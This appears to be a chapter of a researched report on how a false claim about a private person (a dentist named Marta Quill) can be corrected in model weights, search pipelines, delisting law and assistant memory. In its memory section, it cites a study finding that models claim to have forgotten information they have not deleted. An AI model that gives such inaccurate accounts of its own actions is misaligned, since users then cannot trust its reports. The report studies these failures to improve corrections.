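Grasshoff and colleagues cite studies in which comparing a model before and after unlearning made it easier to tell whether a person's data had been in the training set. In one study, which tested simple models rather than large language models, attackers reconstructed the deleted data with high confidence. Exact unlearning gives no protection, because the comparison works however the developer produced the second model. Updating many people's data at once would make it harder to link any one change to a particular person.

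An outsider may be able to tell who was removed from a model without comparing it to the old version. Tiwary and colleagues tested whether answers about removed people looked abnormal beside ordinary answers, and for several unlearning methods they did. If a model writes fluently about every dentist in Galway except one, and produces gibberish about her, the gibberish in effect identifies her as someone who was removed.

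### Copies that are already out

Even a perfect removal changes only one set of weights. A company can replace the copy on its own servers and send its business customers an update, but it generally has no list of the people who have downloaded a public model.

Grasshoff and colleagues note that under European law, a company that has made personal data public must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about a request for erasure, but has no comparable duty for a request for rectification. With a public model, Quill might therefore reach more copies by asking for the claim to be erased than corrected.

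One proposal is to build an update mechanism into published models, like the one in ordinary software. But the files are many gigabytes, and nobody could force users to install the new version. An update also wouldn't fix models that people had already made by fine-tuning the original or merging it with others. Their owners would have to repeat that work on the corrected weights, and if a model is derived from many others, it may be unclear which one introduced the error.

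Copies made after the fix may also repeat the claim, because people who download a model commonly compress it or train it further, and either can bring back what the developer removed. The company could test its own version, find nothing about a revocation and publish it, yet a copy compressed to 4-bit precision on someone's laptop could still produce the claim.

### What retraining and filtering can achieve

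The case for unlearning is stronger when a company can wait until it trains its next model, as the French regulator allows. Retraining a model for one correction would be far too expensive, but including the correction in a training run that is already planned adds little to the cost and leaves no damage to repair. The developer can remove the faulty directory page and keep the dental register, so the next model learns only the true statement.

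Private people also have an advantage, since information that appears rarely in training data is easier to remove. Krishnan and colleagues trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, repeating some of them ten times as often as others. They then used questions and answers to make the models forget where people worked. Accuracy on those questions fell below 20 percent for both groups, but the models still completed sentences correctly about 20 percentage points more often for the frequently repeated people than for the others. In a similar test on OLMo-7B, a model whose training corpus is public, facts that were at least 100 times rarer disappeared faster for the same damage to other knowledge.

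The OLMo-7B test used capitals, books and general trivia rather than private lives. In the smaller models, the gap between answering questions and completing sentences widened with size. Still, the result points in Quill's favour. If the revocation came from one directory, it should be easier to remove than a fact about Stephen King, provided the model learned it. With so few mentions, the model may not have learned it, and trying to remove it would then risk the kind of damage that Kim and colleagues measured.

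Filtering the corpus helps Marta Quill only if it removes false pages about her and keeps accurate ones. A developer who deletes every page containing her name also deletes her entry in the register, and the next model may guess about her. Masking names in general has the same drawback. *Differential privacy*, which adds noise during training to limit any single record's influence on the model, also weakens the true entry as much as the false one.

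The developer must also find the faulty page in a corpus that is not indexed by person, as OpenAI told the Dutch complainant. Unless the directory has corrected its listing, the next web crawl will collect the error again, perhaps along with newer pages that have copied it.

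## Correcting the documents an AI system reads

An assistant that searches the web can give Marta Quill's patients the right answer even if its weights still contain the wrong one. ChatGPT stopped telling its murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen after OpenAI added web search. When an error comes from a page the assistant reads, correcting it is a clerical job again, because somebody can edit the page. But the text passes through several systems between the page and the patient's screen, and any of them can keep an old version.

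### From a web page to an answer

The directory that merged the two dentists has a page headed "Marta Quill". A program called a *crawler* downloads the page and stores a copy. Other software splits the copy into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The software then adds each passage to an index, often with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects have similar numbers.

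When a patient asks whether Marta Quill has lost her licence, the software looks for passages that share words with the question or whose numbers are similar to the question's. It ranks these passages and puts the top few into the prompt, along with the question and the developer's instructions. The model uses this prompt to write its answer.

Splitting pages into passages can cause an error even when every page is accurate. A Leeds newspaper's report from 2019 might mention the city only in its first paragraph. A later passage about Quill losing the right to practise would then be indexed with nothing to show which Quill it concerns. Because it closely matches the patient's question, the model may use it to answer about the Quill in Galway. Some developers attach the page's title to every passage, but this helps only if the title mentions Leeds.

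Someone could correct the answer in five places:

| Place | Possible change | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Source page | Correct or delete the statement | The site's owner |
| Stored copy | Fetch the page again, or delete the old copy | The search company |
| Index | Drop the page, or hide it for some searches | The search company; the site's owner can ask it to leave the page out |
| Ranking | Place the dental register above the directory | The search company |
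| Instructions to the model | Name the sources to trust, or supply a verified fact | The company that runs the assistant |

Quill controls none of them. If a recruitment firm connects an assistant to its own files, the firm fills the roles of both the site's owner and the search company, and Quill can't see the incorrect page.

Correcting the source page usually helps most, because every system that fetches the page again gets the new text. Google's *Right to be forgotten overview* advises people that removing material from the web can work better than removing it only from searches for their name. Google's results change after its crawler next visits the page, and people can ask Google to temporarily block a preview that still shows the old text. A search company could also drop the page from the index its AI uses, though the page would remain available to other companies. Search Engine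 Journal's *How to remove negative content from Google before AI answers cite it*, a guide from the marketing trade press, therefore overstates its case when it describes removal at the source as the only kind that keeps a page out of AI answers.

A company's own products may also update at different speeds. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Index Serving Delayed Compared To Web Results* (November 2024) reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above search results, seemed slower than its ordinary search to drop removed or blocked pages. Google may have fixed this since. During such a delay, Quill could search for her own name, see the corrected listing and assume the error was gone, while her patients still read the old claim in the summary above it.

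Google must let site owners keep their pages out of AI summaries, according to World IP Review's *Google must give publishers opt-out choice from AI-driven search results*. The people described on those pages get no such choice. The opt-out could even hurt Quill if the dental register used it and the directory did not, because the summaries could then draw on the directory but not the register.

The developer's instructions can make a model depend heavily on what the search finds. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the retrieved text. It was about six percentage points less accurate than when it answered without any documents. For example, it correctly answered without documents that Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but replied that it lacked information when the search had missed the relevant page. When the researchers gave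 it true but irrelevant text, it declined to answer. This instruction would protect Quill from hallucinations, because the model would say that it had found nothing, but it wouldn't help her if the search found only the faulty directory.

### Delisting a page from searches for a name

Since 2014, Europeans have had the right to make search engines stop showing certain pages in searches for their names. The master's thesis *From Search Engines to Large Language Models* (Serdaroglu, 2025) traces this right to a complaint that Mario Costeja González made to Spain's data protection authority in 2010. He objected that a Google search for his name led to old newspaper notices about an auction of his home to recover social security debts. The authority upheld his complaint against Google but refused to order the newspaper to remove the notices, because the newspaper had published them lawfully.

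The CJEU agreed with the authority in *Google Spain and Google* (2014). The notices were true, and the newspaper had printed them 16 years earlier. The Court reasoned that searching for a person's name produces a structured overview of their life that would be very hard to assemble otherwise, so a search engine affects privacy separately from the sites it links to, and may affect it more. It held that the person's rights generally outweigh the public's interest in finding a page by name, unless there is a particular reason to keep the link, such as the person's role in public life.

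The right therefore began with true information that was out of date. The Court dealt with false information in a 2022 case, summarised in its *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')* (2022). Two managers of an investment group asked Google to delist critical articles they considered inaccurate. Google refused, partly because it did not know whether the articles were accurate. The Court ruled that a search engine must delist a page if the person proves that a significant part of it is manifestly inaccurate. The person only has to supply evidence they can reasonably find, and doesn't have to win a case against the publisher first.

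The search engine doesn't have to investigate. It may refuse the request if the evidence leaves the matter unclear, and the person can then go to a regulator or a court. Once the search engine knows of the proceedings, it must warn users about them. This warning works much like a note of dispute.

Quill's request about the directory should succeed, since the register contradicts the directory. The EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a company's directory still lists someone who left ten years ago. The EDPB considers the listing obviously inaccurate and would have the search engine delist it.

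By 16 February 2025, Google had received 1.73 million requests to delist 6.8 million web addresses, according to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. It had delisted 51.3 percent of the addresses it had decided on. About nine in ten requests since 2016 came from private individuals. Google received about 178,000 requests in the last 52 weeks of that period, less than a quarter of the number of disputes that Equifax handles in a month. The totals don't show how many people had complained of a falsehood or how many of the refusals were justified.

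Google says in its overview that it isn't in a good position to judge whether claims are true, because it can't call witnesses or take sworn evidence. It gives considerable weight to court rulings, defers strongly to a government's decision to keep a record online, and takes journalists' judgement into account. This approach would help Quill if she sent an extract from an official register, but would count against her if the false claim were in a newspaper.

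People have also had trouble getting their evidence to Google. In October 2026 a Milan court upheld a collective action by members of Algopolio, a digital rights association. Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process* reports that the court found Google relied on overly standardised, automated replies that did not meet the GDPR's requirements on erasure and objection. Adnkronos' *Diritto all'oblio, il Tribunale di Milano ordina a Google* (2026) reports that the court gave Google until 15 November to let people send in documents and to explain refusals clearly. Google told Sky TG24 that it disagreed and would appeal. The CFPB had found much the same faults at Equifax.

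Even a successful request only hides the page from some searches. Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* gives the example of an article about John Smith's trip to Paris. After delisting, Google hides the article from searches for "john smith" but still shows it to people who search for "trip to paris". Google doesn't apply European delistings to its services outside Europe. People who search for Quill also won't learn from a link's removal that she has a licence.

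### Whether delisting covers AI answers

It isn't clear that the right extends to answers written by AI. Google's FAQs say delisting covers its search properties, such as web, image, video and news search, and don't mention AI answers. The EDPB's June 2026 guidance deals only with lists of links.

Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues (2023) argued that systems built on language models are not exempt. According to Jean-Monnet-Saar, which published Serdaroglu's thesis, the thesis concludes that the right could in principle extend to language models, but that enforcing it will require clearer legal guidance and better technology. In 2014, the Court worried that a search engine lets anyone piece together a profile of a person. That concern seems to apply more strongly to an AI assistant, which writes the profile for them.

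However, a remedy that depends on the search term doesn't suit an assistant. A patient may ask which Galway dentists have lost their licences. That question contains no name, so a delisted directory page could still turn up, and the assistant would then name Quill in its answer. An assistant may also turn one question into several searches. To fulfil the right's purpose, the company would have to keep the page out of any answer that mentions her, whatever the patient typed.

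A German court took a different approach in the case of the two publishers whom Google's AI Overviews had falsely linked to scams. It treated the summaries as Google's own words, according to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is contesting the decision. If other courts adopt this view, an AI answer will be a statement for which the company is responsible, rather than a search result with a link to hide. Quill could then object to the sentence itself, and she would have a stronger case for rectification, which delisting cannot give her.

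### When a document contradicts the weights

Correcting a page helps only if the model follows the page over what it learned in training. In most recent tests it did, although the documents were false. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. With nothing else in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. When the models had already answered and were then shown the sentence as a new source that disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent.

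Telling five models to use their own knowledge lowered the rate to between 6 and 71 percent, depending on the model. Even then, the document may affect their answers. *Task Matters* (2025) found that a contradictory document made models less accurate on questions they were supposed to answer from memory alone.

A corrected directory page would therefore probably override a false belief in the weights, provided the search returned no other page about Quill. But the models accepted false sentences just as readily, so a correct belief in the weights gives her little protection from a wrong page. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) gave wrong text to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The model answered only 8 to 13 percent of questions correctly, fewer than it did with no text.

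Well-known facts are harder to displace. After committing to its own answer, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false sentence for 85 percent of the most obscure subjects but only 54 percent of the most famous. A model's confidence also matters. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) found that small open models replaced their own answer with the retrieved one about 42 percent of the time when they could not answer well from memory, and 4 percent of the time when they could. A model is therefore more likely to accept what a page says about a private dentist than about someone famous, whether the page is false or corrected.

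These rates depend heavily on how researchers write the documents. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier experiments that seem to contradict each other. In one, researchers swapped a single name in an existing passage, and models ignored the change about 47 percent of the time. In the other, they wrote fluent new passages, and models accepted about 96 percent of them. Jeripity Venkata argues that the swapped name was implausible because the rest of the passage still fitted the original. If so, the directory should rewrite Quill's whole entry, because changing only "revoked" to "valid" would leave a paragraph about the tribunal that still fits the old status.

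Licence status may also be hard to correct with a document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least likely to persuade models about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Jeripity Venkata used how often people edited each subject's Wikidata entry as a rough measure of how changeable or disputed a fact was and found no effect, but that experiment covered mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film. A dentist can gain or lose a licence, so the first result seems more relevant to her.

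Searches usually return several pages, which may disagree. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work in which models given conflicting passages preferred the one that matched what they had learned in training. A false belief about Quill could therefore lead a model to choose the old story over the register, and cite a source for it. *ConflictScore* (2026) gave GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B contradictory search results and asked for short reports on 100 questions. The models often took one side without mentioning the disagreement. Explicit instructions to balance the evidence helped only slightly.

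A general rule about which source to trust doesn't solve this. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested methods that always favour the documents and methods that always favour the model. Each did well either when the documents were right or when they were wrong, but not in both cases. The paper opens with two answers that faithfully reported what the search had found, one from a forum joke and the other from a satirical article. A model needs some indication of how far to trust each page. For a dentist's licence, the developer could tell it that a dental register is more reliable than a commercial directory.

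### Corrections that never reach the dataset

When a document is corrected, people who copied the original may not get the correction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, October 2026) examined this using errors that institutions had formally corrected, so the right version was not in dispute. Gracia wrote down the method and predictions for each step before running it. Most of the study concerns EU laws. When the EU finds a mistake in a law, it publishes a separate notice called a *corrigendum* and leaves the original text unchanged. For example, the French version of one directive required employers to keep records for at least one year, and the corrigendum changed this to two.

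The study searched a public legal dataset for passages that the EU had corrected. In the 2,082 cases where the search could tell the original and corrected versions apart, 1,989 passages (95.5 percent) still had the error. The dataset's builders had collected the laws but apparently none of the notices correcting them. At least 124 of 1,764 errors also appeared on web pages in another training dataset, 113 of them on pages outside the EU's own sites.

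Gracia then asked five models 59 questions whose answers depended on a correction, without giving them any documents. Of the 295 answers, 57 percent matched neither the corrected nor the uncorrected text, and only one was some form of "I don't know." Of the answers that did match one of the texts, 45 percent matched the uncorrected one, with a wide uncertainty range of 31 to 60 percent because there were so few questions.

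In the most useful test for Quill's purposes, the models were given both the original and the corrected text and had to choose which one applied. They chose the corrected text 53 percent of the time, little better than chance, and naming the law it came from made no difference. The four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second. When each passage included its date and a label marking it as the original or the corrigendum, accuracy rose to 93 percent. The four larger models scored 99 to 100 percent, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, scored 65 percent.

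The labelled test shows that larger models can use a label when they have one, and that a corrected sentence without a date or a label may look no more reliable than the error it replaces. But the test was easy, since the label practically gave the answer. It also put the label in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether labels in training data would help.

The study has other weaknesses. It measured errors in laws, technical standards and scientific papers, not statements about people. A single AI model, Anthropic's Claude, made the readings and judgements, and a law student checked only some examples. The search behind the 95.5 percent figure failed its first check and passed a second after Gracia changed the search rule. A separate test found no sign that a model trained on the legal dataset favoured its errors, so the models' wrong answers may have come from elsewhere. Gracia also co-founded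 Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool used in the study and sells related products, and so has an interest in showing that the problem is serious. The study does publish its data and lists its failed checks and the predictions that turned out wrong.

### A register entry, an old story and a namesake

Suppose the directory now corrects its listing. At Quill's request, the dental register also clarifies her entry with a dated note that she is not the dentist who lost her licence in Leeds. The Leeds newspaper's 2019 story, which is accurate, remains online.

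A patient asks about Quill, and the search returns the register entry and the passage from the story that doesn't mention Leeds. The model treats these as two claims about one woman. If it relies on the newer document, it gives the right answer about the dentist in Galway. But if a patient in Leeds asks about their own dentist and the search returns the same two passages, the model follows the same rule and says that a barred dentist has a licence.

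Dates worked in Gracia's test because the corrigendum replaced the original. Quill's register entry doesn't replace the story, since both are true. The passages themselves need to include a detail that distinguishes the two women, such as a town or a registration number. A note at the foot of a page may end up in a different passage from the claim it corrects, and the search may then return only the claim.

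Delisting would be a poor way to deal with the newspaper story. Quill cannot show that the story is inaccurate, because it is correct about the other dentist. If Google hid it from searches for "Marta Quill" anyway, patients in Leeds who searched for that name would not see it either. The Leeds dentist could ask for delisting herself, but Google is less likely to delist pages about someone's professional conduct, and the public has good reason to see this story. Quill could ask the newspaper to add "Leeds" to the relevant paragraph, though it may decline because it made no mistake.

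The company that runs the assistant could help her most. It could have the software check the dental register whenever someone asks about a dentist's licence, match the town as well as the name, and give the model the whole entry. This would work for every dentist in the register, including those who never complain, and it would give the patient a correct answer instead of none.

Quill could also check this correction more easily than a change to a model's weights, by asking the questions her patients ask and opening the pages the assistant cites. The Wolf River Electric case suggests that she would have to repeat the check periodically and vary the wording. Another site may have copied the old listing, and the search may later rank that copy first. These steps would not change the note that the clinic manager's assistant saved before the directory corrected its page.

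## Correcting what an assistant remembers or infers about someone

The clinic manager could correct his assistant's note that Marta Quill has no licence within seconds of learning it was wrong. But an assistant often stores the same claim in several forms, and it may recreate a deleted note from an old conversation.

### How an assistant remembers

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. An assistant appears to remember people because software saves text from earlier conversations and adds some of it to the prompt in later ones.

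The simplest memory is a list of short notes, such as "Dr Marta Quill, Galway: licence revoked". The user can ask the assistant to save a note, or the model can save one on its own. Developers can give their own assistants a memory with programs such as mem0, which turn conversations into facts and summaries (*Forget the Lineage*, 2026). The software indexes these by meaning so that it can find the relevant ones later. mem0 also instructs a model to add, update or delete entries as new information arrives (Patel, *Supersede*, 2026).

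Notes like these go out of date. ChatGPT began with such a list in April 2024, and a year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that writes a profile from a user's past chats. In June 2026 OpenAI made this process the basis of ChatGPT's memory. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the user's trip. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the profile is continuous prose, sorted into categories such as work and travel.

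Assistants can also search old conversations when a question seems to require it, much as they search documents. An assistant can therefore repeat something it never saved as a note.

Memory affects what an assistant does as well as what it writes. ChatGPT may use its memory to word a web search, so a false note could lead it to search for news of Quill's tribunal instead of her register entry. Claude shares memory between ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks. If the false claim came up in one of the manager's chats, it could then influence a shortlist he asks Cowork to prepare.

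### What users can see and change

Three guides describe the controls users had in the second half of 2026: OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Some controls depend on the user's plan and country.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A summary that may omit details and, on some settings, a list of saved memories | A list of every topic in memory | A summary, and a list of saved instructions |
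| How the user corrects it | Edits the summary or a saved memory, or tells ChatGPT | Edits the topic, or tells Claude | Edits the summary |
| After the user deletes a chat | A memory saved from that chat can remain | Topics saved from that chat remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise answers |
| What the company may keep | Logs of deleted memories, for up to 30 days | Memory, for as long as its rules on keeping chats allow | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to three years |

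Claude gives users the fullest view of its memory, listing everything under topics they can open and edit. ChatGPT's memory summary leaves out details that OpenAI considers less relevant or unsuitable for the summary. ChatGPT may also show which chats, files or memories contributed to an answer, but OpenAI warns that this list may be incomplete. Gemini labels answers that draw on saved information, but Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says the label is sometimes wrong.

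It is unclear how many people use or understand these controls, and some are easy to misread. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes it bring up a fact less often but leaves the source in place. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it back on. Claude's rules for deleted conversations have also changed. In the older version, which Anthropic is phasing out, deleting a conversation also removed what Claude's summary had taken from it, usually within a day. In the new version, the memory stays. A manager who learned the old rule might delete the chat about Quill and wrongly assume the note was gone too.

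### One correction, five copies

Suppose the manager asked ChatGPT about Quill in March. By May, the claim that she lost her licence is in five places: the original chat, a saved memory, the summary, a shortlist in his ChatGPT file library, and an email in his connected Gmail account. Quill then hears why the clinic rejected her and sends him an extract from the dental register.

He tells ChatGPT to forget that she lost her licence, and it deletes the saved memory. OpenAI may keep a log of that memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, which is unlikely to affect Quill. The other four copies matter more. Deleting the memory doesn't change the March chat, and if he deletes that too, ChatGPT can still find the claim in the shortlist or the email. OpenAI therefore tells users to remove information from every source that contains it, and warns that the changes can take time to work.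 Google similarly tells Gemini users to both delete the chats and disconnect the app that contains the information, because Gemini can use whichever remains. If they change or delete an email instead, Gemini may take days to reflect the change.

The claim may also return after he has removed it from the summary. ChatGPT keeps updating the summary from past chats, so it may add the revocation again if the March chat is still there. Deleted debts similarly returned to Equifax's files when a furnisher sent them again.

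Correcting the note may work better than deleting it. The manager could write that Quill holds a licence and that her namesake in Leeds lost hers. When the software next reads the March chat, it would also have a statement that contradicts that chat, whereas deleting the note would leave the chat as the only evidence about Quill. This assumes that the model gives more weight to the correction than to the older claim.

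The note may have reached other companies by then. Anthropic suggests a prompt that people moving to Claude can give their old assistant to get a list of every memory it has stored about them. Google's *Make the switch* describes a similar import into Gemini, which can include personal relationships. If the manager switched assistants in April and kept both accounts, he must now correct the claim in each. OpenAI may also use his chats and what ChatGPT remembers to improve its models, unless he has opted out.

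### What remains after a request to forget

Researchers have recently started to measure how well memory systems delete information. According to *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), some systems store the same fact in a raw conversation, an extracted statement and a compressed note, and deleting one copy leaves the others in place.

Related messages can also reveal the fact. *MemCut* (2026) tested this with 456 secrets in long conversations, marking the messages that disclosed each secret and those from which a reader could infer it. The researchers removed the disclosures, then had a model choose ten more messages to delete. A second model given the remaining traces directly could still recover 39 to 76 percent of the secrets. Removing the disclosures reduced what the assistant's own search could find much more than it reduced what remained in storage, so a user who checks a deletion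 by asking the assistant questions will tend to overestimate how much was deleted.

Asking the assistant whether it has forgotten something is even less reliable. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that current models fail to delete information on request even when they claim to have forgotten it. Later messages often depend on earlier ones, so removing only the messages that match the request leaves the information in others. Ohrimenko proposes recording which messages each message depends on, so that the software can trace related messages and remove them together.

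*Forget the Lineage* applies the same idea to notes that a model has written. In its experiments, a small model copied 14 of 35 secrets exactly into its own notes. The proposed system encrypts every note with a key calculated from the keys of the notes and messages it was derived from. When the user asks the system to forget a message, it destroys that message's key, and everything derived from the message becomes unreadable. An attacker with all the files recovered all 35 secrets after ordinary deletion and none with this system.

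Such thorough deletion can also erase information that should be kept. When a system writes summaries that build on earlier summaries, each note may depend on more than a hundred messages, and forgetting 1 percent of the messages erased 74.8 percent of the notes. If the manager used such a system to remove the claim about Quill, he might lose most of what it had saved about the other applicants. Quill needs the software to change one statement and keep the rest, which these systems don't do.

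### Whether the new fact replaces the old one

The best-known test of this is a set of 78 questions in LongMemEval, a benchmark for assistants' memory. Each question is about a fact that someone mentions in one conversation and updates in a later one. Patel compared models' answers when they could read the relevant conversations in full with their answers when they had to rely on their own notes. In the second case, a model read the conversations once, one at a time, and rewrote its notes after each.

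GPT-5.4 answered 92 percent of the questions correctly from the full conversations and 77 percent from its notes. When asked where a woman called Rachel had moved, it replied that it had no information about her, but the correct answer was the suburbs. Most errors arose because the model had dropped the updated fact from its notes or never overwritten the old one.

The notes could be only 300 characters long, roughly 50 words, much less than a commercial assistant can save. But more space didn't help in a second experiment with an older model, GPT-4.1 mini. When the history grew from about two conversations to 48, the model's accuracy fell from 68 to 28 percent, and it stayed at 28 percent when the notes could be 24 times as long. That experiment used only 25 questions, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Patel also cites OpenAI's own evaluation of how well ChatGPT updates outdated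 information, where the success rate rose from 9.4 percent in 2024 to 75.1 percent in 2026.

A model can also fail to use a correction that is in its input. MemoryAgentBench, another benchmark, includes a task with numbered statements in which later ones replace earlier ones. For example, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. The right answer on this task is Kyd, although Beaumarchais really wrote the play.

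Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, used 74 of these questions to measure the effect of leaving the old statement in place. They first gave two small open-weight models the new statement and three unrelated ones, and both models answered every question correctly. They then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated one. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6 percent and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8 percent, and in all 50 errors the model chose the outdated fact. The instructions had told both models that higher-numbered statements were newer.

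These scores probably exaggerate the risk to Quill. The new statements were invented and the old ones were often true, so the models may have relied on what they had learned in training. *CMI-Mem* (2026) makes the same criticism of this task after testing a much newer model, Qwen3.7-Max, on it. A true correction won't face that problem unless the model also learned about the revocation in training. Even so, Poikarayil and colleagues recommend that memory systems mark replaced facts as inactive, so that the model doesn't have to choose between two versions each time.

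Both benchmarks mostly score the final answer. HaluMem, a 2025 benchmark, separately scores how well a system saves, updates and uses memories, because it can also save a false memory from an accurate conversation and repeat it later.

People often reveal that a note is wrong without mentioning the note. The manager might remark that Dr Quill has just started at a clinic across town, which suggests that she has a licence. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants notice such implications. In one of its 400 scenarios, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The researchers then ask the assistant whether the user still cycles to work, request a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and ask for a commuting plan without mentioning bicycles or the leg.

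The best of the models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave acceptable answers 55.2 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 15.7 percent of the time. Newer models have since replaced both. The wording of the question made a large difference. When the old and new statements were about the same thing, such as where someone lives, Gemini recognised the outdated one in 92 percent of direct questions but in only 30 percent of questions that took the old fact for granted. The manager's rejection letter takes the revocation for granted in the same way.

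Chao and colleagues also examined how LightMem, the most successful of the existing memory programs they tested, handled outdated notes. When new information arrived, LightMem found the outdated note among its closest matches in 60.5 percent of cases, but it marked only 3.3 percent of those notes for updating. The old and new notes then both stayed in memory.

Their own prototype, CUPMem, reviews related notes whenever new information comes in, marks each one as current, outdated or uncertain, and answers only from the current ones. It raised the accuracy of the same older model, GPT-4o mini, from 8.7 percent without a memory program to 68 percent. This suggests that the design of the memory can matter more than the strength of the model, though the same researchers built both the test and the prototype. CUPMem did worst, at 32 to 43 percent, on ordinary requests that never mention the outdated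 fact, such as a request to rank job applicants.

### Guesses that nobody writes down

An assistant can also act on a belief about a user that isn't in its saved notes. Suppose Quill asks an assistant about loans for dental equipment, and it infers from her phrasing that she is a dental nurse. It then simplifies its explanations and leaves out loans for practice owners. The guess doesn't appear in her memory settings because it was never saved. Even if she deleted every note, the assistant could make the same guess in the next conversation.

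In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave models comments by real Reddit users and asked them to infer details such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. In one example, the model inferred that a writer lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a traffic rule the city is known for. At that rate, about one guess in seven is wrong, and the person has no list of the guesses to check for errors.

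In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues built something close to such a list. They trained simple classifiers to estimate a user's age, sex, education and socioeconomic status from the numbers inside an open-weight Llama 2 chat model. A dashboard next to the chat showed the estimates as they changed. If a user corrected one, the software shifted the model's internal numbers towards the new value, which also changed the answers. In a small study, users liked being able to see the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers.

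With such a dashboard, Quill could see that the model had underestimated her education and correct the estimate. But the dashboard covers only attributes for which someone has trained a classifier, and a wrong reading may be the classifier's mistake rather than the model's. Only the company can access the internal numbers of a closed model such as ChatGPT's. The controls in the three guides let users change saved text, past chats and connected sources, but not view or edit those numbers.

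Limits on what an assistant may save don't stop it from guessing either. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health or religion, which keeps them out of later conversations. But it can still infer someone's religion from a question about fasting and adapt its answer. Workplace assistants make less sensitive guesses. According to Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory*, Gemini Enterprise infers users' location and style preferences, and lets them state their name, role and industry.

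For now, the practical way to correct a guess the assistant hasn't written down is to tell it the truth and have it save that. Quill gives up little privacy by saying she is a dentist. But someone whom an assistant wrongly treats as ill has to discuss their health with a company to correct the mistake, and may reasonably prefer to put up with it.

### Notes about people who are not the user

The account holder controls what an assistant remembers, but the assistant's notes often describe other people. Anthropic lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude remembers. Google offers Gemini users insights about their relationships and the people around them, drawn from sources such as the users' email and photos. The other people described in these notes have no settings page for correcting them and usually no way to know the notes exist.

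Some limits on what an assistant saves indirectly protect people its users mention. Claude never saves criminal history, even if the user asks, so it should not keep a note that Quill, a dentist, was convicted of fraud. But a regulator can revoke a dentist's licence without a criminal case, so this rule probably wouldn't stop Claude from saving that Quill had lost hers.

European law gives Quill more control over her data than the settings do. A clinic that uses an assistant to choose staff is a data controller, so she can ask the clinic for a copy of her data and have errors corrected. The GDPR also generally requires an organisation that got someone's data from another source to tell that person, normally within a month. In practice, the clinic can comply only if it remembers that its assistant keeps notes and that one of them might be about her.

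On Claude's business plans, the clinic could find the note but not easily change it. The account owner can't view or edit an employee's memories, but administrators can export them with the conversation history. The clinic could search an export for Quill's name and ask the manager to correct the note. Anthropic doesn't log employees' edits to their memories, so the clinic would need a second export to confirm the correction. The owner's only direct remedy is to switch off memory for the whole organisation, which permanently deletes everyone's memories.

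If the manager used a personal account, the clinic might not know about the note. Quill's position is even weaker when the user is a private person, such as a patient choosing a dentist, because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities. Quill would then have to turn to the AI company. Google says it processes information about other people that users give Gemini, for example to summarise an email from a named contact. Quill could ask Google for a correction, but she can't report a response she has never seen.

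An AI company also has good reason not to search its users' accounts for mentions of Quill. The patient may have told the assistant about an illness in the same conversation, and a service that let people look for their own names in other people's chats would expose those users. A company could avoid this by having software check notes about named people against public registers without revealing the notes to anyone. That would help correct licences and similar facts, but a register can't be used to check a patient's remark that Quill was careless.

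Companies also run agents whose memory doesn't belong to any individual user. Suppose a bank's customer-service agent saves a note that Walter Pruitt refuses to pay a $4,200 card debt that actually belongs to the other Pruitt. Walter may speak to the agent every week without seeing the note. When he explains that Equifax has removed the card from his file, the agent may lose that information or keep it alongside the false note, as the systems in these tests did. The bank could show customers the notes its agent keeps about them, just as Equifax must show people their entries before and after a dispute. Nothing technical prevents this, but the bank might want to withhold some notes, such as those about suspected fraud.

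The assistant could help Quill by saving the source and date of each claim. The manager has no reason to doubt a note that she "has no licence", but if the note recorded that a directory listed her licence as revoked in March, he would know where to look, and the software could check that page again before using the note. For licences, the assistant could ignore its notes and rely on the dental register.
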